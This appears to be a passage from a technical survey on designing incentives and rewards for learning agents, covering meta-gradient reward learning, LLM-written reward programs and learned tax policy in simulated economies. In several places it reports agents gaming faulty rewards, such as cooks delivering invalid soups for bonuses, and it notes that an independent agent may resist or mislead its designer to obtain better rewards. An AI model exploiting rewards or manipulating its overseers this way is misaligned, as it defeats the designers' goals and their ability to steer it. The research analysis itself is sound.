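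A harder test had ten players, and the designer benefited only if all of them chose the same action. Some players were "avaricious", meaning they learned more slowly when payments exceeded a threshold, which let them collect payments for longer. Each player had one of three possible thresholds, one of them infinite, giving 59,049 combinations. The designer couldn't identify avaricious players with small payments, because everyone behaved alike below the threshold. When it chose incentives to reveal the players' types, it identified them almost perfectly after 30 rounds, while random incentives took more than 300. Over the full 500 rounds, a designer that spent the first 30 exploring this way did nearly as well as one that knew the players' types from the start.

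*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) describes a designer that doesn't need a list of learning rules. The designer observes how the agents' policies change under small random incentives, typically only five times, and fits a polynomial to the changes. Because so few observations would normally give a poor fit, the method rules out any polynomial that would produce impossible probabilities or have agents move towards actions that give them lower payoffs. The designer then uses the fitted polynomial to plan several steps ahead, applies the first incentive and plans again.

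Canyakmaz and colleagues steered learners in the stag hunt and in games where play otherwise cycles or becomes chaotic, and did better than two standard fitting methods given the same few observations. They also prove that some polynomial comes arbitrarily close to any smooth learning rule, but they do not prove that five observations are enough to find it. The avaricious players show a weakness of exploring with small random incentives, because a learner may respond quite differently to large ones. However, Huang and colleagues designed that test to make exploration difficult, and they had to adapt the rival method to run it.

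### Steering a large population

Tracking each agent's policy is impractical when there are thousands of agents. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* extends steering to *mean-field games*, which have so many similar agents that each one responds only to the distribution of behaviour across the population. The designer doesn't know the agents' base rewards or how their actions change their situation. In each round, it observes the population's overall behaviour and the path of one randomly chosen agent.

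The agents must have low *adaptive regret*, but they don't have to follow a Markovian rule. Low adaptive regret means that over any stretch of time, they earn nearly as much as the best fixed policy for that stretch would have earned. Low ordinary regret would not be enough because the designer changes its target as it learns, and good results under an early target could offset poor results under a later one.

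If the agents have no base rewards, the designer can steer them to any chosen policy without knowing how the environment works. For example, if there is one situation with two actions, A and B, and the designer wants everyone to choose A, it pays each agent that chooses A twice the share of the population that chooses B. If 30% choose B, the payment is 0.6, and it falls to zero as they switch to A. When a share $y$ chooses B, the average agent earns $2y^2$ less than it would by choosing A. The agents' regret limits the total of these losses. If regret is at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, then on average at most 7% of the population chooses B, and the designer pays at most 0.14 per agent per round.

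To find the best target, the designer keeps every model of the environment that fits its observations and steers towards the policy that looks best under the most favourable model. Either that policy is good, or the result shows that the model was wrong. The designer changes its target only when it has doubled its observations of some action in some situation, so changes become rare. For agents that learn by a standard gradient method, the average shortfall from the best result and the average payment both shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving either takes 16 times as many rounds. In Yorulmaz and Başar's setting, the designer must also work out hidden preferences from single outcomes. They prove the same rate for the shortfall but only $T^{-1/8}$ for payments, so halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds.

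When the agents have base rewards, the designer tries to cancel them by topping up every action to the highest possible reward. This top-up can be wasteful, and the theorem bounds only what the designer spends beyond it. In a stag hunt population where the highest reward is 5 and everyone already gathers for a reward of 2, keeping them gathering would cost 3 per agent per round, even though they would gather without any top-up.

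### Samples, resets and unfamiliar learners

These methods differ mainly in where the designer gets its experience.

| Method | Practice in simulation | Experience with the real agents | Can it avoid resetting them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training over lifetimes | 500,000 to 128 million learning steps per small game | None needed | Yes |
| MERMAIDE | Many episodes with 15 agents | None, or one 200-round episode | Only without practice |
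| Inferring the rule from a list | Unlimited, for every rule on the list | One run, with 30 of 500 rounds for exploration in the ten-player test | Yes |
| Steering a large population | None | All of it | Yes |

A designer with a good simulator can therefore learn with much less experience of real agents, but it may meet a learner unlike any it trained on. Training over lifetimes does not protect against this, because the designer's policy is fixed and the simulated agents all learned by gradient steps of the same size. The experiment with people is its only test on agents that learn differently. MERMAIDE's results are better evidence because they cover many mismatches between training and test agents. Its performance declines gradually as agents explore more than those in training, and it fails completely in at least one case.

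Huang and colleagues assume that the true rule is on the designer's list. They also give a bound on the loss when the true rule is only close to one on the list, but this bound grows with the number of rounds. If the predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.001 at each update, the bound over 500 rounds is half the highest value the designer's goal can take. They suggest using neural networks to represent a much wider range of rules, but this would make their method of exploring inefficient.

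The population method doesn't rely on a list that could be wrong, but some simple learners violate its regret condition. An ε-greedy agent that explores in a tenth of all rounds keeps making suboptimal choices, so its average regret doesn't shrink to zero. If the whole population in the two-action example behaved like this, 5% would choose B in every round, and the designer would have to pay everyone else 0.1 per round forever.

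## How is this related to meta-learning a reward function?

The designers described so far add incentives to rewards that agents already have. Someone who trains a single program has more freedom, because they choose its entire reward function. Since 2009, researchers have found many cases in which a program achieves its trainer's goal better when its reward differs from that goal, and they have developed methods for learning such rewards automatically. MetaGrad applies the kind of gradient used in this work to several agents at once.

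### Rewarding something other than the goal

A reward function can evaluate an agent's behaviour, and it can also guide the agent while it learns. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, describe a designer who evaluates with one function and can choose another for guidance. Choosing the guiding function is the *optimal reward problem*. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined its solution as

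$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal R}\; \mathbb E\big[F(h) \mid \text{the agent learns from } r\big]$$

Here $h$ is everything that happens in the agent's lifetime, including its early mistakes, $F$ is the designer's score for that lifetime, and the average is over the environments the agent might face. The agent tries to maximise $r$ and never sees $F$. The best $r$ therefore depends on how the agent learns and how long it lives, as well as on the task.

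Singh and colleagues treated $F$ as evolutionary fitness and tested the idea on a simulated animal. The animal lives on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one lifetime to the next. Eating raises its fitness and drinking doesn't, but the animal can't eat when it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst, with animals that learned by Q-learning for 75,000 steps.

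Every reward function that beat the best one based on food alone also penalised thirst. The best of these gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so thirst lowered a hungry animal's reward by 0.04. The size of this penalty mattered a great deal, because some rewards made drinking too attractive, which kept the animals much better watered but led to lower fitness. With unlimited time, Q-learning would discover without the penalty that drinking makes eating possible, so the penalty helps by making the animal learn this sooner.

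### A short-sighted agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that such rewards help by making up for an agent's limitations. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with food in cell 5. It starts in cell 0, steps left or right, and returns to cell 0 after eating. Stepping left from cell 0 leaves it there. The designer only cares how often the agent eats.

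Suppose the agent looks just one step ahead. If food is the only reward, both directions look equally good until it reaches cell 4, so it wanders at random and needs 21 steps per meal on average. If the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for every step to the right, the agent walks straight to the food in 5 steps. An agent that could plan five steps ahead would take 5 steps under either reward.

Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors, where reaching a worm can require planning eight steps ahead. They gave the bird a bonus for actions it hadn't recently tried in its current position, and tuned the bonus separately for each planning depth. The bonus made no difference to a bird that could not plan and acted randomly, or to one that could plan eight steps or more. At planning depths in between, it helped a lot, in some cases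 as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

In a second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit but couldn't see a worm until it was standing on it. Rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far worse than a bird that moved at random, which ate one every 167. With the best bonus, it ate one every 13 steps. A bird that also kept track of where it had already looked ate one every 9.

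### Bonuses that cannot mislead

A badly chosen bonus can make things worse. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak et al., 2023) gives the example of a grid where reaching the goal earns 100 and entering the central square earns 50. The designer meant the 50 to encourage the agent along the way, but the agent can collect it repeatedly by walking in and out of the centre.

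*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In the corridor, $\Phi$ could be 0.1 times the cell number. Ignoring discounting, this adds 0.1 for a step right and subtracts 0.1 for a step left, so going back and forth adds nothing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

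However, Gupta and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change a basic policy-gradient learner's average update and can make its updates noisier. The average stays the same because, from any state onwards, the added rewards sum to an amount that doesn't depend on what the agent does next. The short-sighted agent in the corridor benefits because it counts only the first of these rewards, while a policy-gradient learner adds them all up.

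### Learning a reward by gradient

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every candidate. Later in 2010, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis) replaced this search with a gradient method that improves the reward within a single lifetime. It works for agents that plan with a model of the environment. Planning turns a reward function into behaviour, so the designer can treat the reward's parameters as policy parameters and adjust them by policy gradient. Sorg and colleagues proved that the method converges, typically to a local optimum. They also showed that if the reward function is flexible enough, a suitable reward can compensate for an arbitrarily bad model.

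Agents that learn need an extra step, because the reward affects their behaviour only through their updates. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, add this step for an agent that receives the task's reward, called *extrinsic*, plus a learned *intrinsic* reward. A neural network with weights $\phi$ produces the intrinsic reward, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. After an episode, the agent's parameters become

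$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big[G_t^{\text{ex}} + \lambda\,G_t^{\text{in}}(\phi)\big]$$

where $G_t^{\text{ex}}$ and $G_t^{\text{in}}$ are the discounted sums of each kind of reward from time $t$ onwards. Only the last term depends on $\phi$. The rest of the calculation is MetaGrad's, with one agent and no spending to subtract. It multiplies the effect of $\phi$ on the agent's update by the effect of that update on later extrinsic reward. The first factor is

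$$\nabla_\phi\theta' = \eta\lambda\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big(\nabla_\phi G_t^{\text{in}}\big)^\top$$

MetaGrad plays a new episode to measure the second factor. Zheng, Oh and Singh instead reuse the old episode and correct for the difference between the two policies.

Their agents scored higher with the learned reward than without it on all 15 Atari games they tried, and by more than 10% on nine. However, they reported the best of up to 24 settings for each game with the learned reward, but used only the default settings without it, so some of the gain may come from tuning. The learned reward also helped in four of five simulated robot tasks where the agent received its accumulated reward only every 20 steps, and hurt in the fifth.

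A designer can also change how the learner counts its rewards. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the discount factor and a related setting that controls how far the learner relies on its own predictions of future reward. They update the agent on one batch of experience and test the result on the next, using fixed reference settings so that the test doesn't change with the settings it is meant to judge. To include the effect of earlier updates cheaply, they keep a running total

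$$z \leftarrow \mu z + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \phi}$$

where $f$ is the agent's latest update, $\phi$ now stands for the settings, and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older updates fade. This method set a new record across 57 Atari games at the time.

Neither method gives an agent a reason to explore now to benefit much later episodes. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) therefore score a reward function by the total extrinsic reward an agent earns over its lifetime, from its first random policy to the end of training. Each lifetime starts with a new agent, and only the reward function carries over. Balaguer and colleagues later scored their designer in a similar way. Differentiating through thousands of updates is infeasible, so Zheng, Oh and colleagues differentiate through only a few and train a second network to predict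 the extrinsic reward the agent will earn in the rest of its lifetime.

In one test, an agent had a lifetime of 200 episodes to find and revisit an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout. A good reward function has to send the agent to places it hasn't visited until it finds the goal, and then back to the goal. This requires memory, so the reward function takes the agent's entire history as input. Zheng and colleagues report that their learned rewards still worked for different kinds of learner and when the effects of actions changed. Policies copied from earlier agents transferred poorly, because the new agent has to unlearn old behavior. An agent given only a reward function can learn for itself which actions earn reward.

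### Following every update or skipping to the end

These methods *unroll* the agent's learning, meaning they store its updates and differentiate back through them. *Implicit differentiation* instead assumes that the agent has finished learning and computes how its final policy would shift if the reward changed slightly.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose a player also receives a reward for unpredictability, equal to $\kappa=0.5$ times the entropy of its policy. With a bonus $b$ for cooperating, its policy gradient is

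$$p(1-p)\,\big[(b-1)-\kappa\theta\big]$$

so it stops learning at $\theta^*=(b-1)/\kappa$. A bonus of 0.5 gives $\theta^*=-1$, or 27% cooperation.

If the designer unrolls one update with a step size of 0.01, raising the bonus by 1 changes $\theta$ by only 0.002. The full effect is 1,000 times larger, and the designer would have to unroll about 700 updates to capture half of it. Implicit differentiation gives the full effect without unrolling, because differentiating the stopping condition $(b-1)-\kappa\theta^*=0$ yields $d\theta^*/db=1/\kappa=2$. Raising the bonus by 0.1 therefore raises eventual cooperation by about 4 percentage points.

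For a general policy, let $\Delta(\theta,\phi)$ be the agent's average update. Learning stops where $\Delta(\theta^*,\phi)=0$, and differentiating this condition gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -\left(\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\phi}$$

Computing the inverse for a neural network takes a lot of memory and computation because the matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. Gupta and colleagues approximate the inverse with a series that avoids storing the matrix, so memory and computation grow only in proportion to the number of weights. Their method, BARFI, takes the task's reward and a person's possibly mistaken advice about how to earn it, and learns how much each should count in every state. It also favours rewards that work with a low discount factor, since the agent can then learn soon after acting whether it did the right thing.

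They tested it on balancing a pole (CartPole, scored out of 500) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar, scored out of 1). The advice rewarded actions that a known policy would take, except in the last column, where it rewarded high speed.

| Method | CartPole, good advice | CartPole, bad advice | MountainCar, good advice | MountainCar, partly useful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
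| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Advice simply added to the reward | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Shaping based on the advice | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI did little harm when the advice was good and prevented failure when it was bad. However, the last row is not a fair test of potential-based shaping, because its advice depends on the agent's action and the classical guarantee covers only rewards based on states.

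BARFI has no equivalent guarantee and relies on its outer optimisation to detect bad advice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an earlier two-level method for weighting shaping rewards also lacks a theorem that the optimal policy stays the same.

### When the implicit gradient can be trusted

Gupta and colleagues assume that the agent's learning converges and that the matrix has an inverse. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, give conditions under which the gradient exists and the designer's learning converges:

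- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The agent receives an entropy reward with weight $\kappa>0$.
- Its other rewards are bounded and change smoothly with the designer's parameters.
- The designer's objective is also bounded and smooth.

The entropy reward does most of the work. It gives the agent exactly one optimal policy, which shifts smoothly as the reward changes:

$$\nabla_\phi \log\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\big(\nabla_\phi Q^*(s,a) - \nabla_\phi V^*(s)\big)$$

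Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ is the value of the state. The designer can estimate both derivatives by watching the trained agent and adding up how much each reward it collects would change with $\phi$. This estimate requires no second derivatives or matrix inverse.

If the designer's gradients are accurate, their average squared size after $K$ revisions shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. If the gradients are estimated from samples, it shrinks roughly in proportion to $K^{-2/3}$. In both cases the designer approaches a point where no small change helps, which may not be the best reward function overall.

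A small entropy weight satisfies the theorem but can make the gradient useless. With a weight of $\kappa=0.05$ in the prisoner's dilemma, a player with a bonus of 0.5 cooperates about once in 22,000 rounds, and raising the bonus by 0.1 barely changes the cooperation rate. Near a bonus of 1, the same increase raises cooperation by tens of percentage points. This is close to the sudden jump in cooperation that a designer faces when players calculate their best reply.

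Yang, Gao and Yuan also trained game-playing and robot-control agents from comparisons between pairs of recordings, the approach behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their method beat three others on five of six tasks, in some cases only slightly. On the Atari game BeamRider, it scored about 8,460, compared with about 6,120 for the standard method. But its learned reward predicted the comparisons correctly only about 54% of the time, compared with 85% for the standard method. So a reward can train an agent well and still describe people's preferences poorly.

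The outer objective can be how well a model fits a dataset, rather than a task score. In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) use this objective to learn the reward that trains the model. For normally distributed data, they derive exactly which reward of a certain form is best. This reward penalises errors less where the data are noisier.

### Reward functions written by language models

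A gradient method can adjust only the parameters of a reward function whose form someone has already chosen. A language model can instead write the whole function as a program, train an agent on it and revise the program. Like evolution strategies, this approach needs no derivatives of the agent's updates.

*Eureka* (2024) made the idea well known. Its language model proposes several reward programs, reads statistics from the resulting training runs and writes improved versions. Later systems search more systematically. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to combine and mutate programs that reward an agent for imitating an expert. *READY* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) evolves rewards for agents that learn to design optimisation algorithms, and shares discoveries between several such tasks.

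Training statistics show whether a reward works but not which of its terms misleads the agents. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) adds measurements meant to identify such terms directly. It studies teams of two agents, each learning from its own reward.

Two of their tasks come from Overcooked, a cooking game. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the cooks, so one must pass onions and dishes to the other, who has the pot. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20. The game's built-in bonuses give 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot and 5 for picking up any cooked soup, even one that nobody ordered. Agents trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 episodes. All were invalid, and 386 contained only one onion.

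The first diagnostic replays a recorded situation twice. In one version the agent performs an action, such as picking up a soup, and in the other it stays put. The diagnostic computes

$$g = \sigma\,\big[r(\text{act}) - r(\text{stay})\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is $+1$ if the action is useful and $-1$ if it isn't. A negative $g$ means that the reward favours the wrong choice. Picking up an invalid soup gives $g=-5$ under the built-in bonuses.

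The second diagnostic is for a foraging task in which two agents must collect each item of food together. It finds the food that both can reach soonest and checks whether the reward favours moving towards it. The hand-written reward gave agents an average of 0.056 for moves that brought them closer to their own nearest food but took the team further from a shared target. The repaired reward penalised such moves by 0.010 and gave nearly three times as much for progress towards a shared target.

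A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read these measurements, revised the reward program and tested its changes in short training runs. After two rounds, each with two candidate programs, Urgun and Gungor froze the best program and trained new agents on it five times. The table gives average task scores, with foraging scored out of 1. In Asymmetric Advantages, the third task, the cooks each have a complete kitchen but are better placed for different jobs.

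| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Written by hand | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Language model, Eureka's method | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| Language model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Language model with tools and diagnostics | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

Using diagnostics gave the best results everywhere, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the table. In Forced Coordination, the 95% confidence interval for the lead over the hand-written reward runs from −8.8 to 50.3. With twice as much training, the lead over Eureka's method shrank from 22.1 to 4.9. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so a lucky search could account for some of the difference. In Asymmetric Advantages, the model found the problem with invalid soups without diagnostics and did almost as well. People also had to write the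 diagnostics for each task, which requires some idea of what might go wrong.

### The same total, paid to a different agent

The repairs in Forced Coordination are more informative than the final scores. The model first penalised invalid soups, and the cooks stopped making them but then delivered nothing. It next rewarded both cooks for each useful ingredient placed in the pot and added a small penalty for picking up a dish too early, and the score in that training run rose to 110.7. The winning version also rewarded the supplier whenever the other cook collected a valid soup, and reached 128.7.

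Urgun and Gungor then tested the effect of changing only who gets the credit. Under the winning reward, placing an ingredient earns the cook at the pot 4.5 and the supplier 1.5. They trained new agents with all 6 going to the cook at the pot, which gave the supplier little reason to learn to pass onions. The average score fell by 67.7 points to 0.4, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The hand-written reward failed in the same way when only the acting cook received the bonus.

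This result depends on each agent learning from its own reward. If both learned from the team's total, moving credit between them would change nothing. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) had already extended the optimal reward problem to teams with a shared goal in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*. They looked for individual rewards that lead to better team performance than giving every agent the team's reward.

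### From one owner to independent agents

In these teams, one designer still owns all the agents and can rewrite everything they are rewarded for. Independent agents differ in several ways:

| | Agents the designer owns | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses how they learn? | The designer | The agents or their owners |
| Do base rewards persist? | Only if the designer keeps them | Yes |
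| Do incentives cost anything? | No, they are numbers in a program | Usually |
| Can training start again? | Yes | Rarely outside a simulation |
| Do agents respond to one another? | Only in teams | Usually |
| Might they resist? | They may exploit a faulty reward | They may also mislead the designer or leave |

The two approaches also change rewards for different reasons. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's. But two players in the prisoner's dilemma will defect however well they plan, because the conflict is in their payoffs. Better agents may therefore have less need for learned intrinsic rewards, but they would still need incentives to cooperate.

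An outside designer also can't remove the players' original payoffs, and has to pay for any reward it adds. A designer who owned both players could delete those payoffs and give 0.01 for cooperating, but an outsider has to offer more than 1 to outweigh the gain from defecting. Multiplying every reward in the simulated animal's world by 100 would leave its best policy unchanged and cost nothing, while multiplying payments by 100 makes them 100 times as expensive. A method borrowed from single-agent reward design therefore needs a budget or a cost term, because rewards can no longer be chosen purely for how well agents learn from them.

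Potential-based shaping fails for a more basic reason. It is guaranteed to preserve the Nash equilibria of games with several agents, which is useful if the designer wants to speed up learning without changing the outcome. But in a social dilemma the designer wants to change the outcome. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, has only one state, so shaping would add the same amount whether a player cooperates or defects.

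Unrolling also works with several agents, as MetaGrad shows, as long as the designer can predict each agent's update. Implicit differentiation is harder to extend, because the agents' joint behaviour may have several resting points even when each agent has a single best response. In the stag hunt with an entropy weight of 0.2, both players can settle on hunting more than 99% of the time or on almost never hunting. The implicit gradient describes small shifts around one of these points, but not how to get from one to the other. Raising the entropy weight to 0.5 leaves a single resting point, where the players hunt only 2% of the time.

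An incentive designer can use trial and error over learners' whole lifetimes only in simulation. Testing each of Singh and colleagues' 3,240 reward functions for a single lifetime would take 243 million steps, and no tax office could try 3,240 tax codes. A designer can still train on many simulated learners, as MERMAIDE does. Learned rewards have transferred to new kinds of learner, which is encouraging, but those learners had no competing rewards of their own.

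Two other techniques look worth borrowing. A designer that looks one update ahead undervalues payments whose benefits come later, and Zheng and colleagues' network for predicting the rest of a lifetime's reward could estimate those later benefits. Urgun and Gungor's replay test could check an incentive before anyone receives it, by comparing what an agent would gain from the wanted action with what it would gain from the alternatives. The test would have to include the agent's base reward, which an outside designer may not know.

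The hardest difference to deal with is that an independent agent can resist, behaving badly now to get a better reward function later. The prisoner's dilemma player did this when it held out for a bonus of 1.9. When the designer writes the agent's learning code, the agent makes the same update that the designer differentiates through. The cooks that delivered one-onion soup exploited their current reward, but they weren't trying to change the next one. More accurate gradients don't help against an agent that resists, because they only lead the designer to the wrong incentive faster.

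## Do learned incentives work in simulated economies, with people and with language models?

In most of the games described so far, you can work out the right incentive by hand, so it is easy to tell whether a designer has found it. Taxation is a harder test because nobody knows the best income tax, even for a tiny economy. A learned tax also has to compete with formulas that economists have developed over decades.

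The best-known early attempt is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), which trained a designer to set taxes in a simulated economy while the workers it taxed were also learning.

### Gather-Trade-Build

The economy is called Gather-Trade-Build. Workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, sell them to one another and build houses. A house takes one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill, which never changes. Moving, gathering, trading and building all cost effort. A worker's utility is

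$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} - L$$

where $C$ is the number of coins it holds, $L$ is its total effort so far, and $\eta$, a positive number, makes each extra coin worth less than the one before. An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The main version has four workers, and other versions have ten.

At the start of each tax year, the designer sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. A worker who earns 50 coins pays the first rate on the first 9 coins, the second on the next 30 and the third on the last 11. All the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The designer sees everyone's income and possessions but not their skill.

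Zheng and colleagues measured welfare in two ways. One multiplies total income by equality, which is 1 when everyone has the same number of coins and 0 when one worker has them all. The other is an average of the workers' utilities that gives poorer workers more weight.

After training, the less skilled workers gathered and sold materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses. Output was highest and equality lowest without taxes.

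### Training the workers before the designer

Most actions in this economy cost effort and few earn anything, so an untrained worker easily learns to do nothing. High taxes make this more likely. To prevent it, Zheng and colleagues trained in stages:

1. The workers practise without taxes for 50 million steps, while the cost of effort gradually rises to its full level.
2. Taxes begin, with a cap on the rates that gradually rises. The designer's training objective rewards it for choosing unpredictably, so the workers experience many different tax schedules.
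3. The reward for unpredictability fades, and the designer starts to improve its taxes while the workers keep learning.

The second and third stages together last a billion steps, or about a million ten-year episodes. When the designer started improving its taxes too early, it failed, partly because the workers it was learning from did not yet respond sensibly. Even with the stages, welfare fluctuated widely early in training.

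The stages probably also solve a problem that makes ordinary reinforcement-learning designers fail in games like Escape Room, where an incentive changes behaviour only after the agents' next update. The workers here can see the current tax rates, so once they have practised under many schedules, they can respond to a new one straight away. The designer then gets feedback within the same episode.

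### Against the economists' formula

The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on an extra coin earned at income $z$ to

$$\tau(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e(z)}$$

Here $G(z)$ is the weight the welfare measure gives to people who earn more than $z$, and $a(z)$ is large when many people earn about $z$ and few earn more. The *elasticity* $e(z)$ is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin. With $G=0.5$ and $a=2$, the tax rate is 20% if the elasticity is 1 and about 8% if it is 3.

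In a simple economy where 100 workers each make one decision and the Saez formula's assumptions hold, the learned taxes nearly matched the formula. In Gather-Trade-Build with four workers, they raised weighted utility by 8% and income times equality by 12% compared with Saez. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. Each number of workers had ten training runs. The learned taxes also produced the highest average welfare on four other maps, with five runs each, though one of their leads over US federal rates was not statistically significant.

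To give the formula its best chance, the researchers tried many values for the elasticity and used the one that led to the highest welfare, about 3. A standard regression on data from the simulation gave 0.87. The two numbers differ because the workers trade, while the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax leaves everyone else's income unchanged. Only the most skilled worker earned enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. When that rate went up, this worker bought fewer materials, the price of materials fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less.

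However, the US rates often scored higher than Saez on income times equality, especially with ten workers, so a lead over Saez can overstate the lead over the best existing alternative.

The workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years, which lowers their total tax when the rate falls as income rises. For example, if the rate is 60% between 39 and 160 coins and 10% above that, a worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays a total of 145 on the income above 39. A worker who earns 39 in one year and 281 in the next has the same total income but pays only 85. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under the US schedule, where rates rise with income and uneven earnings increase the tax. The avoidance reduced the revenue from the learned taxes, but they still raised the most.

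With four workers, the learned rates were highest between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues admit that they have no intuitive explanation for such schedules. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, object that the learned rates were above 50% at every income and up to 80% on low incomes, which would make it hard to win political support for them. The four-worker schedule does not fit that description because its rates were low between 9 and 39 coins, but it would also be hard to explain to voters.

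### A second team's results

Yang and colleagues tested MetaGrad, which accounts for the workers' next update, in the same economy. They also reimplemented the AI Economist from the published information. This was not an exact replication, because their map was smaller and their episodes were a tenth as long.

With staged training, Yang and colleagues' version of the AI Economist achieved high welfare for a time but finished no better than the US federal rates. It taxed the three lowest brackets at more than 50%, and the least skilled worker stopped gathering. Yang and colleagues suspect that introducing taxes after an untaxed stage destabilised the learning, and that the settings for the stages are hard to tune. MetaGrad beat the US rates without staged training. With staged training, it beat them in three of four runs, but in the fourth, welfare collapsed late in training.

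Four runs per method are too few to estimate how often such failures happen. One collapse in four runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. The disagreement between the teams is consistent with Rawat's (2026) warning in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that these algorithms are brittle and that small implementation choices can decide whether they work at all.

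### How equal incomes can inflate the score

Yang and colleagues examined one of the MetaGrad runs with staged training at three points, and its early peak in welfare is the most informative part of their experiment. After 1,300 episodes, heavy taxes on skilled workers had made incomes nearly equal, and welfare, measured as income times equality, was at its highest. Output then fell sharply, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900. The designer changed its taxes, and between episodes 25,000 and 100,000 output recovered while equality stayed roughly constant.

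A small example shows why equalising incomes was so attractive. Two workers earn 30 and 10 coins, which gives an equality of 0.5 and a score of $40\times0.5=20$. If the designer taxes everything and shares it out equally, each worker gets 20 coins, equality rises to 1 and the score doubles to 40. The workers learned to work without taxes, so they carry on as before until they learn from further updates that extra work no longer pays.

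The score in this example returns to its starting value of 20 only when output has halved and both workers have 10 coins. One has lost 20 coins and the other has gained nothing. A designer that looks only a little way ahead can therefore do real damage while its score is still higher than when it started. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, output took tens of thousands of episodes to recover. A government that made the same mistake would put people through a real recession while it learned.

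### Language models as taxpayers and tax designers

A language model can read a tax schedule and choose how much to work without any change to its weights, whereas reinforcement-learning workers need millions of steps of practice. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used one model, Llama-3.1-8B, to play both the designer and 100 workers. Each worker had a skill level drawn from US census data and a description, for example of a 32-year-old founder who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Workers could choose to work anywhere from 0 to 100 hours a week. The designer could change each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points per tax year, and its prompt included the best schedules so far.

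Lengthening the tax year improved welfare substantially, up to a point. The designer reached 62% of the best known welfare with 8 steps per year, 85% with 64, and 90% with 128, but longer years brought no further improvement. The workers needed about 120 steps to finish adapting to new rates, so a designer that revised its taxes sooner was evaluating them before the workers had fully responded.

The paper's results contradict its abstract, which states that the designer improved on Saez. With seven tax brackets, the language model's schedule raised welfare by 93% compared with US rates, while a schedule labelled Saez raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better with three brackets. Both Saez schedules started from the language model's own schedule and improved it, so they show that better taxes existed close to that schedule, but not how well the Saez formula would have done by itself.

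The 93% is also less impressive than it sounds. In the seven-bracket test, workers lost utility whenever the language model judged they would be dissatisfied with their taxes. Karten and colleagues set this penalty so that getting one bracket wrong would halve a worker's utility. Removing the dissatisfaction could therefore double a worker's utility even if nobody earned or kept more money.

In another experiment, the workers could elect the designer. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office and ended up with about a third more utility than the other worker.

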